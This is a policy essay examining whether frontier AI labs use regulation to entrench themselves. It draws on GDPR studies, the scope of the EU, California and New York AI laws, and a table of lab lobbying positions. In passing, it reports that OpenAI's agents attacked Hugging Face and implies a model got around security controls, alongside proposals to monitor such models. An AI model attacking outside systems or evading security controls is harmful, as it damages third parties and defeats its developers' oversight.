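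The largest suppliers lost less than the others. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17%, from 146 to 171, and in advertising it rose 25%. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, they kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

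By the end of 2018, sites were using as many suppliers as before the law, and overall concentration was back to within 1% of its old level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery might mean that the effect was temporary, or that websites became less careful because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Sites had also been adding suppliers before the law, so some of the recovery may be ordinary growth. The study measured market shares, not prices, so it can't show whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

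The most useful finding for AI is that the big suppliers gained because websites chose them. They may have seemed more likely to comply, or may have offered a better product. A hospital or bank could choose a famous lab over a start-up for the same reasons. In that case, a legal exemption would not help the start-up, because its customers would still worry about their own liability.

#### Mobile apps

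The app study reports the largest figures but has the weakest evidence tying them to the law. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the number of new ones by 47.2%. Apps that would have become popular were lost almost as often as ones that would have failed, because developers can't tell in advance which will succeed. Using an economic model, they estimated that the fall in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third.

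*Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that about 100,000 apps left the app store each quarter in the year before the law took effect, and 600,000 left immediately afterwards.

A reply, *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, argues that the study lacked a control group and overlooked Google's own clean-up. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then removed outdated apps. The number of apps in Google's store began falling steeply weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, saw no similar drop, which seriously weakens the claim that the law removed a third of all apps.

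The law probably did remove some apps. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Google's removal of old apps doesn't obviously explain a fall in new ones, although its stricter reviews might. But losing small apps doesn't necessarily benefit large companies, and the headline results don't show how much of the lost business went to them.

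#### Venture investment

Regulation can protect incumbents if it makes it harder for young firms to raise money. A study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States between January 2014 and April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a press release from the study's publisher, reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to American ones after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The fall was 30.3% for ventures up to three years old and about 31% for ventures that depended more on data. The GDPR would produce this pattern if it burdened new, data-heavy firms most.

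In a later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimated that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals led by European investors fell by 12.98%, but that fall could have been due to chance. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by European investors, which made up for part of the loss. Two of the four researchers had support from Data Catalyst, a policy group. That support is as relevant to judging their study as a grant is to judging a safety researcher's work.

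Comparing Europe with the United States could exaggerate the damage. If each had 100 deals and the law moved ten from Europe to the United States, Europe would lose 10% of its deals, but its 90 would be 18% below the American total of 110. The earlier study found similar results when it compared Europe with the rest of the world, so deals moving to the United States can't easily explain the whole fall. Some other shock to Europe in 2018 might explain part of it.

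Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the literature, including his own work, and concluded that it has "largely—though not universally" found harm to firms, with smaller ones suffering more. He also stresses that the GDPR reached so many countries and companies that researchers struggle to find anyone it didn't affect. Regulators did pursue the largest companies, and by September 2022 the seven largest fines had all gone to Amazon, Meta and Google, while most fines were €10,000 or less.

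The studies are good evidence that regulation sometimes favours large companies. But the law they examine has no size exemption, so they are a better guide to AI rules that cover companies of all sizes than to rules written for a few frontier labs.

### Whom the AI laws cover

Three AI laws differ in scope. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, takes effect in January 2027.

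| Law | Whom it covers | Basic duties | Heavier duties, and who has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Companies that put a general-purpose model on the EU market | Document the model, inform businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, summarise the training data | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk", normally above 10^25 operations: test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure, report serious incidents |
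| California SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, don't retaliate against whistleblowers | Those with revenue above $500 million: publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same developers as in California | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Those with revenue above $500 million: publish and follow a safety framework, register with a new state office and help to fund it |

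None of these laws makes a developer wait for a regulator to test and approve a model before releasing it, so none creates the queue Sacks describes. California and New York apply their most expensive requirements only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to those companies. A smaller company that trained a frontier model in California would still have to publish reports on its models, but much of that information would come from tests it had probably already run.

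Revenue measures what a company can afford, but not how dangerous its model is. A new lab could raise billions from investors, train a model as powerful as Anthropic's and avoid the heavier duties until its revenue reached the threshold. This favours entrants over incumbents, contrary to the charge of regulatory capture, but it also weakens the law's protection against catastrophe.

The EU rules don't exempt companies with low revenue. A small developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has the same main duties as Google, although it can try to persuade the European Commission that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with revenue of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 75% of revenue, for one with revenue of €20 million. Regulators have to fine in proportion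 to the offence, so a small firm is unlikely to face the maximum, but an investor deciding whether to back it would still notice the size of the possible fine.

### How the rules reach smaller firms

Falling computing prices will bring more developers over any fixed threshold. On the assumptions used above, a training run of 10^25 operations already costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost of a run of 10^26 operations would fall from $140 million to $35 million in four years and about $9 million in eight. Ball objects to thresholds based on a model's characteristics for this reason, and warns that they will eventually cover firms that can't afford to comply.

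His objection is stronger against the EU's law than against California's or New York's, because a small firm that passes 10^26 operations is still below the two states' revenue threshold. Better training methods also weaken the objection, because they let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations and so build a more capable model without crossing the compute threshold.

Legislators can raise a threshold, and the Commission can change the EU's without a new act of parliament, but they may not do it in time. Dickinson describes how agencies become so burdened by procedure that they stop updating their rules, which lawyers call ossification. Ball would rather regulate frontier firms as a whole than individual models, partly because developers now change their models almost weekly. The $500 million test is a step towards that approach.

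Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, rarely brings a start-up under the frontier rules. California counts the computing a developer has used itself, so a firm doesn't become a frontier developer by making small changes to somebody else's very large model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third would cost nearly $5 million at the prices used here, far more than most fine-tuning costs.

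Start-ups that buy access to a lab's model may have to pay some of the lab's compliance costs. If a lab with revenue of $20 billion passed on its full $2 million compliance cost, its prices would rise by about 0.01%. The paperwork that customers demand could cost a start-up more. A bank might ask every supplier for the kind of safety framework that the law requires only from the largest labs. Websites seem to have been similarly cautious under the GDPR, preferring suppliers they trusted. The EU rules partly offset this by requiring model providers to give technical information to the businesses that build on their models.

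Other parts of the EU AI Act apply directly to small firms, because they depend on what a system does. A five-person company that sells software for choosing job applicants would have to meet the rules for "high-risk" systems, which have not yet taken effect. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value.

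The study behind the proposal also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures that providers of high-risk systems must have. A company without one would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. If that company sold 20 systems at €170,000 each, the set-up alone would take 6% to 10% of its revenue. Many large manufacturers already have such procedures. These estimates predate ChatGPT and don't cover general-purpose models, which the original proposal left out. They still suggest that the strongest argument that the EU's law hurts start-ups concerns its rules for hiring software and similar products, not the rules meant to prevent catastrophe, which the safety donors care most about.

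### Open-weight models

Start-ups can build on open-weight models without paying a frontier lab. A rule that stopped the release of these models would therefore help closed labs by removing competitors and leaving the labs' customers with fewer alternatives. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their particular risks. He also says that open models only partly prevent concentration, because someone still has to pay for the computing to run them.

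The EU places lighter duties on developers of open models. A developer that publishes its model's parameters and lets anyone use and change the model freely doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption ends if the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then reduce serious risks from the model, even though it can't monitor or recall it.

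The developer of an open-weight model could test it before release and keep dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons, out of the training data. If regulators accept that as enough, open release can continue. If they expect safeguards to withstand a hostile user's attempts to remove them, no open-weight developer could reliably comply, and the rule would effectively ban the open release of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The effect of the EU AI Act on open models therefore depends more on how the Commission enforces it than on its wording.

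California allows open release and doesn't require developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model. An open-weight lab can publish a framework that explains what it tests before release and then follow it. It has to report critical incidents, but it will learn about fewer of them than a company that can see its users' requests. The reporting duty may therefore be lighter in practice for the open lab, and the state may hear about fewer incidents.

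### Incumbents without rules

Even without regulation, the largest AI labs would have more chips, customer data and money than a newcomer. They would also decide for themselves what counts as a safe model, and buyers with no other way to judge safety might choose the best-known name. A public standard that a small lab could afford to meet would let it show that its model was as safe as Anthropic's. Required reports would also let customers compare the two labs' test results.

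Dickinson prefers older laws, such as those on negligence, fraud and contracts, because they apply to everyone and don't need rewriting for each invention. He argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench the companies already selling it. But lawsuits have fixed costs too. If a case costs $2 million to defend, a firm with revenue of $20 million pays 10% of its revenue and a firm with $20 billion pays 0.01%, and courts don't exempt defendants with revenue below $500 million. A small developer might be sued less often because there is less money to win from it, but a single bad case could put it out of business.

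## What rules have the frontier labs lobbied for?

A lab that wanted to use regulation against its competitors would lobby for rules that cost them more than they cost the lab. Companies also lobby for one law in place of many, or for weaker rules for everyone, which let a lab avoid regulation without holding its competitors back. Critics often call all three regulatory capture. The aims can overlap, since a single federal law may also be weaker than the state laws it replaces.

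### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

Some of the best evidence for the charge of regulatory capture dates from 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. He proposed a new agency that could revoke the licence of any company that broke safety standards. Altman added that the rules shouldn't slow down start-ups or open-source developers, and OpenAI wrote a week later that less capable models should need no licence. But a start-up would still need one to build a model as capable as OpenAI's.

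*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six Senate hearings, starting with the one in 2023 at which Altman proposed a licensing agency. The 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, so senators heard mostly from the companies they were thinking of regulating. Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more serious competitors by then, so a barrier to entry would have helped it more than in 2023. His reversal therefore counts against the theory that the licence was a plan to keep competitors out, though it also suggests that OpenAI's support for strict rules depended on the political mood in Washington.

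OpenAI asked the EU for lighter rules. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper in 2022 arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The EU was considering whether its AI Act should place general-purpose models in the high-risk category, which carries heavy obligations. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not place them there, but other companies had also lobbied for that result.

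In 2021, Google asked for the EU's AI Act to leave out open-source software. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes its argument that such software is "critically important to AI innovation". The final Act exempts many open-source systems, but not those it classes as high-risk. Two experts told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), that Cédric O, a former French official, had lobbied for a provision to exempt Mistral, the Paris start-up he co-founded. That provision would have helped a smaller challenger to the American incumbents. Neither exemption would have added to a competitor's costs.

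### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which forced the labs to take public positions on a detailed bill. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model then caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

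In California, a bill's sponsors are outside groups that ask a legislator to introduce it and often help write it. SB 1047's sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led group Encode, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, and Encode has had money from Jaan Tallinn's fund. Most of the companies that supposedly gain from AI regulation opposed the bill. It is therefore much better evidence for the charge that effective-altruist funders shape AI regulation than for the charge that incumbents shape it to their own advantage.

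OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive talent and companies out of California. Yew and Judge report that the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for "discrete open-source exceptions throughout the bill". Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

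Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 as legislators amended it. In July it said it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed rules before any harm had occurred, and it wanted to drop a proposed regulatory office. Dario Amodei argued against legislating "too prescriptively, too early" because the science of testing models was so new. In August legislators removed the office and the criminal penalties for false safety statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a disaster. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he wasn't certain.

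Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether companies used a model in risky settings. A law that met his first objection would reach more small developers than SB 1047 would have.

If OpenAI, Google and Meta had expected the bill to protect them from competition, they would have had a reason to support it, but they may have decided the protection was worth less than the cost of the audits and lawsuits. Anthropic's amendments weakened the bill by lightening every large lab's duties, so they gave Anthropic no advantage.

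### SB 53 and the fight over state laws

In 2025 Wiener returned with SB 53, a narrower bill that is now California law. Anthropic endorsed it that September. The company preferred federal rules but argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington" (quoted in CX Today's *OpenAI's Push on Regulation*).

In August, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to align California's rules with national and emerging global standards, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI urges Governor Newsom to harmonize California AI regulation* (2025). OpenAI suggested that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed either the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement, so it might have had to do little else to comply. A new competitor could have signed the EU code, but it would have needed an agency's cooperation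 to get a federal agreement.

The larger fight was over preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. This would have replaced many binding state laws with one voluntary, and therefore weaker, federal arrangement. Congress then considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

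A single national law could help small firms more than large ones. If a company spent $200,000 a year on compliance in each of ten states, one federal filing at the same price would save it $1.8 million a year, which matters far more to a start-up than to Google. However, California and New York already exempt small companies from the most expensive duties in their frontier AI laws. The large labs therefore have more to gain if Congress preempts those laws, especially if it replaces them with something weaker.

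### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture. In a reply on X to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director, defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

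Amodei replied a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), saying that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. He also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

The second argument is more convincing because it is commercial. A start-up that builds its product on Anthropic's model Claude pays Anthropic, so a law that put the start-up out of business would cost Anthropic money. But the argument doesn't apply to start-ups that train their own frontier models, or to the large labs that compete with Anthropic directly.

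Sacks's charge could still be true if SB 53 cost OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI more than it cost Anthropic, but the law probably added little to any of their costs. All five companies had published safety frameworks by the time Newsom signed it. Anthropic had published its policy first, in 2023, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to meet the same standard. SB 53 did make it harder for any of the five to abandon its framework quietly.

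The dispute resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker spoke on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", although Sacks noted that Amodei hadn't addressed the claim himself, as Kahn reported. Even if Amodei did make the prediction, it would not show which laws Anthropic wanted.

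Amodei argued that it is too simple to see regulatory capture in every rule, as he said Silicon Valley libertarians do, or to see regulation as a limit on corporate power, as he said people elsewhere do. His claim that Anthropic's proposals favour smaller competitors is fair for SB 53, but not for Anthropic's position on Chinese labs.

### Chips and open-weight models

Anthropic has consistently asked for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. In July 2025 it welcomed much of President Trump's AI Action Plan but called export controls a crucial next step. That December Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security and a former technology policy official in Biden's White House, testified on *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* before a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025).

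Export controls hold back Chinese labs and cost chipmakers sales. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and it might find them easier to buy if Chinese companies can't compete for them. The controls therefore restrict Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic, by design. But many people who own no shares in Anthropic support them on security grounds. Anthropic has also restricted sales of its own services to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei says has cost it significant revenue.

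OpenAI has also asked for protection from Chinese competitors. In the March 2025 submission in which it asked for preemption, it described the Chinese lab DeepSeek as state-controlled and proposed that the United States and its allies ban Chinese models that created privacy and security risks.

Open-weight models became a larger threat to OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, when a Chinese lab released Kimi K3. It came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs that it suspected of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two labs as sharing a position that open-model advocates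 opposed, and pointed out that closed labs would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

Their alliance ended within the week. On 24 July, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open-weight models, according to the trade site PPC Land. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that many such models run on, led the effort. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

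Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He said that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals, and acknowledged that it would shield American labs from competition. "That has never been my goal," he wrote, in a post quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Anthropic's three requests were to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation, and safety-test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei's main example of the danger was biology, where he fears a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus far faster than anyone could produce a defence.

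The testing rule would also apply to Anthropic, but Anthropic already tests its models, and a strict pass mark would be harder for an open-weight developer to meet. The limits on chips and distillation would almost entirely affect Anthropic's competitors, most of them Chinese. Amodei can therefore truthfully say that he opposes a ban while supporting measures that would slow many of the companies a ban would affect. His fears about viruses and dictatorships would also lead him to ask for these measures, so the requests don't show whether those fears or commercial interests matter more to him.

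In June 2026 the American government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, and critics said the company's warnings about AI had helped bring about the ban. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carries a *Financial Times* analysis of public statements that year. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 in every 1,000 of OpenAI's. These counts don't prove that the warnings contributed to the ban. If they did, they hurt Anthropic's own business, which a company using fear to restrain its competitors would not have wanted.

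### OpenAI asks for more rules

OpenAI became more willing to support regulation in 2026. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, calls the strategy "reverse federalism". *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) explains that states would pass similar laws, which Congress would then turn into a national standard. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* presents the strategy as a fallback after the industry's push for friendly federal legislation stalled.

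OpenAI still lobbies for a single rule, but the rule it supports has become stricter. It now backs California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which adds mandatory outside audits to the reporting that the other two states require. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, told *Politico* that he was pleasantly surprised by the company's support for the Illinois bill.

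In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. One expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's intention. The request came a month after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the company also needed to repair its reputation.

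On 9 September OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It wanted Congress to require:

- common methods for testing and independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
- monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
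- tests of a model's alignment that it must pass before release

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists these duties, which would bind OpenAI and its competitors. The written notice requirement would have applied to OpenAI that summer. If a government office rather than the developer decided whether a model passed, the last duty would work much like the licence Altman proposed in 2023 and rejected in 2025, with the same risk of delays for new labs.

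#### SB 813 and AB 1405

OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills that day, including SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern independent checks on AI developers. State Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of SB 813 let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use a model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damage the model had caused. This scheme closely resembles Dean Ball's proposal for private governance. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* describes the bill OpenAI endorsed as a framework for independent safety assessments, while Nair's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* says it makes them compulsory.

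A voluntary certificate would mainly help companies such as OpenAI that expected lawsuits and could afford to be certified, while compulsory assessment would add a fixed cost for every developer the law covered.

The 2025 version of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by law, and would let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency. This would help to address complaints about evaluators with close ties to the labs or their donors. But if few auditors enrolled, they could charge higher fees, which would be harder for a small lab to afford than for OpenAI.

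Nair calls OpenAI's plan a regulatory moat but also reports that the plan's national rules would exempt start-ups and open-weight models. With those exemptions, the rules could protect OpenAI only from other large labs, and Nair doesn't show that they would cost those labs more than they would cost OpenAI.

### Permission to slow down

After Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier" and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to go ahead. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He objected to suspending antitrust law so they could "form a cartel", to an approval system that would override product liability, and to evaluators policing competitors that weren't at the frontier. He thought a company that demanded its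 preferred rules before slowing down was seeking regulatory capture.

Sacks is right that either lab could slow down alone, but it might then lose its lead to the other. An agreement would solve that problem, but antitrust law can prohibit competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. AI companies therefore asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Companies would need that exemption whether they sincerely feared their own models or wanted a cartel.

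The effect on competitors depends on who has to slow down. If the two leaders are a year ahead and only they halt for six months, everyone else can halve the gap. If the agreement also stops the others, the leaders keep their whole lead and spend less on computing. Sacks's objection to policing smaller competitors is therefore the strongest part of his argument. A slowdown that covered only frontier companies would be hard to describe as an attempt to entrench them.

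On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but the accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It places no legal duty on anyone. It would help the companies avoid regulation if Congress treated it as a reason not to pass a law.

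### How often the labs sought each kind of rule

The table classifies each position by its main effect. "Accept duties" means the company supported rules that would bind it at least as much as its competitors, or opposed removing such rules.

| Date | Company | Proposal | Position | Likely effect on rivals | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Google | EU AI Act | Exempt open-source software | Lighter duties for open developers | Weaken |
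| 2022 | OpenAI | EU AI Act | Don't class general-purpose models as high-risk | Lighter duties for all model developers | Weaken |
| May 2023 | OpenAI | US licensing agency | Proposed it | Possible delays for new frontier labs | Restrict rivals |
| July 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 | Asked for less enforcement before harm | Lighter duties for all large labs | Weaken |
| August 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | SB 1047 | Opposed it | No new duties for anyone | Weaken |
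| August 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047, as amended | Cautiously favoured it | New duties for all large labs | Accept duties |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Federal preemption | Asked for it | Fewer state duties for companies that take part | One rule |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Bans on some Chinese models | Proposed them | Chinese labs lose customers | Restrict rivals |
| June 2025 | Anthropic | Moratorium on state AI laws | Opposed it | Large labs still face state laws | Accept duties |
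| July 2025 | Anthropic | Chip exports to China | Asked for strict controls | Chinese labs get fewer chips | Restrict rivals |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | SB 53 | Asked to count federal or EU commitments as compliance | Less work for labs that have made them | One rule |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | SB 53 | Supported it | Duties mainly for the largest labs | Accept duties |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Matching state laws | Supported them | Similar duties for large labs in each state | One rule |
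| July 2026 | Google, OpenAI | Letter defending open-weight models | Signed it | Open developers stay free to compete | None of these |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Distillation and tests of capable models | Asked for curbs and compulsory tests | Heaviest for Chinese and open-weight labs | Restrict rivals |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Additions to SB 53 | Proposed them | More duties for large labs | Accept duties |
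| September 2026 | OpenAI | Compulsory national rules | Proposed them | Shared duties, perhaps with delays for new labs | One rule |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | SB 813, AB 1405 and two other bills | Supported them | Depends on who must pay for assessments | Accept duties |
| September 2026 | Six companies | White House accord | Signed it | None in law | None of these |
| 2026 | AI companies | Antitrust exemption | Asked for it | Depends on who has to slow down | Restrict rivals |

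Of the 20 entries, five would mainly restrict competitors, four would weaken rules and four would replace many rules with one. In another five, a company accepted duties. Three of the five attempts to restrict competitors were aimed mainly at Chinese labs or would affect them most. Only Altman's proposed licence and the antitrust exemption seem likely to have held back American competitors if adopted. The companies did not get the licence and, so far, have not got the exemption.

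Anthropic took six of these positions on its own. In three it accepted duties, in one it asked for a weaker bill, and in two it sought rules that would bind others more than itself. Its public positions therefore give little support to Sacks's charge that it wants to crush American start-ups. They give much more support to the claim that it wants to restrain Chinese competitors, which Anthropic would probably admit.

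A letter counts the same as a long campaign in this table, and some entries could fit two categories. The table also includes only publicly known lobbying. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so the table probably understates how often companies try to weaken rules.

### What studies of the industry's influence found

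Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom worked for a company that developed general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what policy captured by industry would look like and which channels of influence mattered most. In 15 interviews, participants mentioned agenda-setting, such as a company promoting its own safety policy as the model for regulation, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy.

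Most of the experts interviewed feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted that it mattered. One said that AI developers hadn't yet made enough money from their products to be thinking about moats, but Anthropic's revenue has since made that argument out of date. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a good reason for doubt. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured.

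The interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047, and the sample was small and partly chosen for convenience. The first author was a fellow at RAND, whose AI work Open Philanthropy had funded. The study examined industry influence, not donor influence, so it has little bearing on the charge about donors' funding.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 examples that matched its patterns of corporate capture. The most common were arguments against regulation, such as the claim that it stifles innovation, and companies breaking or stretching existing laws. The counts cover only what journalists reported, so they could miss quiet attempts to shut out a competitor. Even so, they fit Ball's observation that technology companies have rarely lobbied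 for regulatory moats in recent decades.

Yew and Judge argue that labs can use safety research to resist regulation. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. A lab first says that its tests are rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, so the public can trust its voluntary policy. It then says that the science of testing is too young for legislators to write binding rules. Governments and universities respond by funding more research on testing, which makes the voluntary policies look more credible and legislation seem less urgent.

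Amodei's remark about SB 1047 fits the second step. But Yew and Judge analyse arguments and documents. They don't measure whether safety research delayed any law, and they say the research may still make AI safer. Later events are mixed evidence for their theory. Anthropic supported SB 53, which made published safety frameworks compulsory for the largest labs, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require tests before release. The White House accord fits the theory better. Yew and Judge are both affiliated with a Berkeley centre that Open Philanthropy helped to launch, so the donors' money has also supported critics of the labs' safety claims.

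Companies could also capture regulators by supplying most of the technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, mass mailings and unusable files, which reduced the sample from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand. They then compared groups, controlling for comment length.

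Businesses cited less evidence than every other kind of organisation. In a comment of typical length, businesses made about four citations, trade associations almost seven, civil society groups just over nine and universities nearly ten. Individuals cited even less than businesses, at about two and a half. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the formal arguments to the groups that represent them.

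Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. However, their study counts citations, and a company can describe its own systems in detail without citing anything. The study also doesn't cover private meetings or show what officials did with the evidence. Tran and colleagues cite other research in which businesses had a disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

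## Did AI money decide races in the 2026 US elections?

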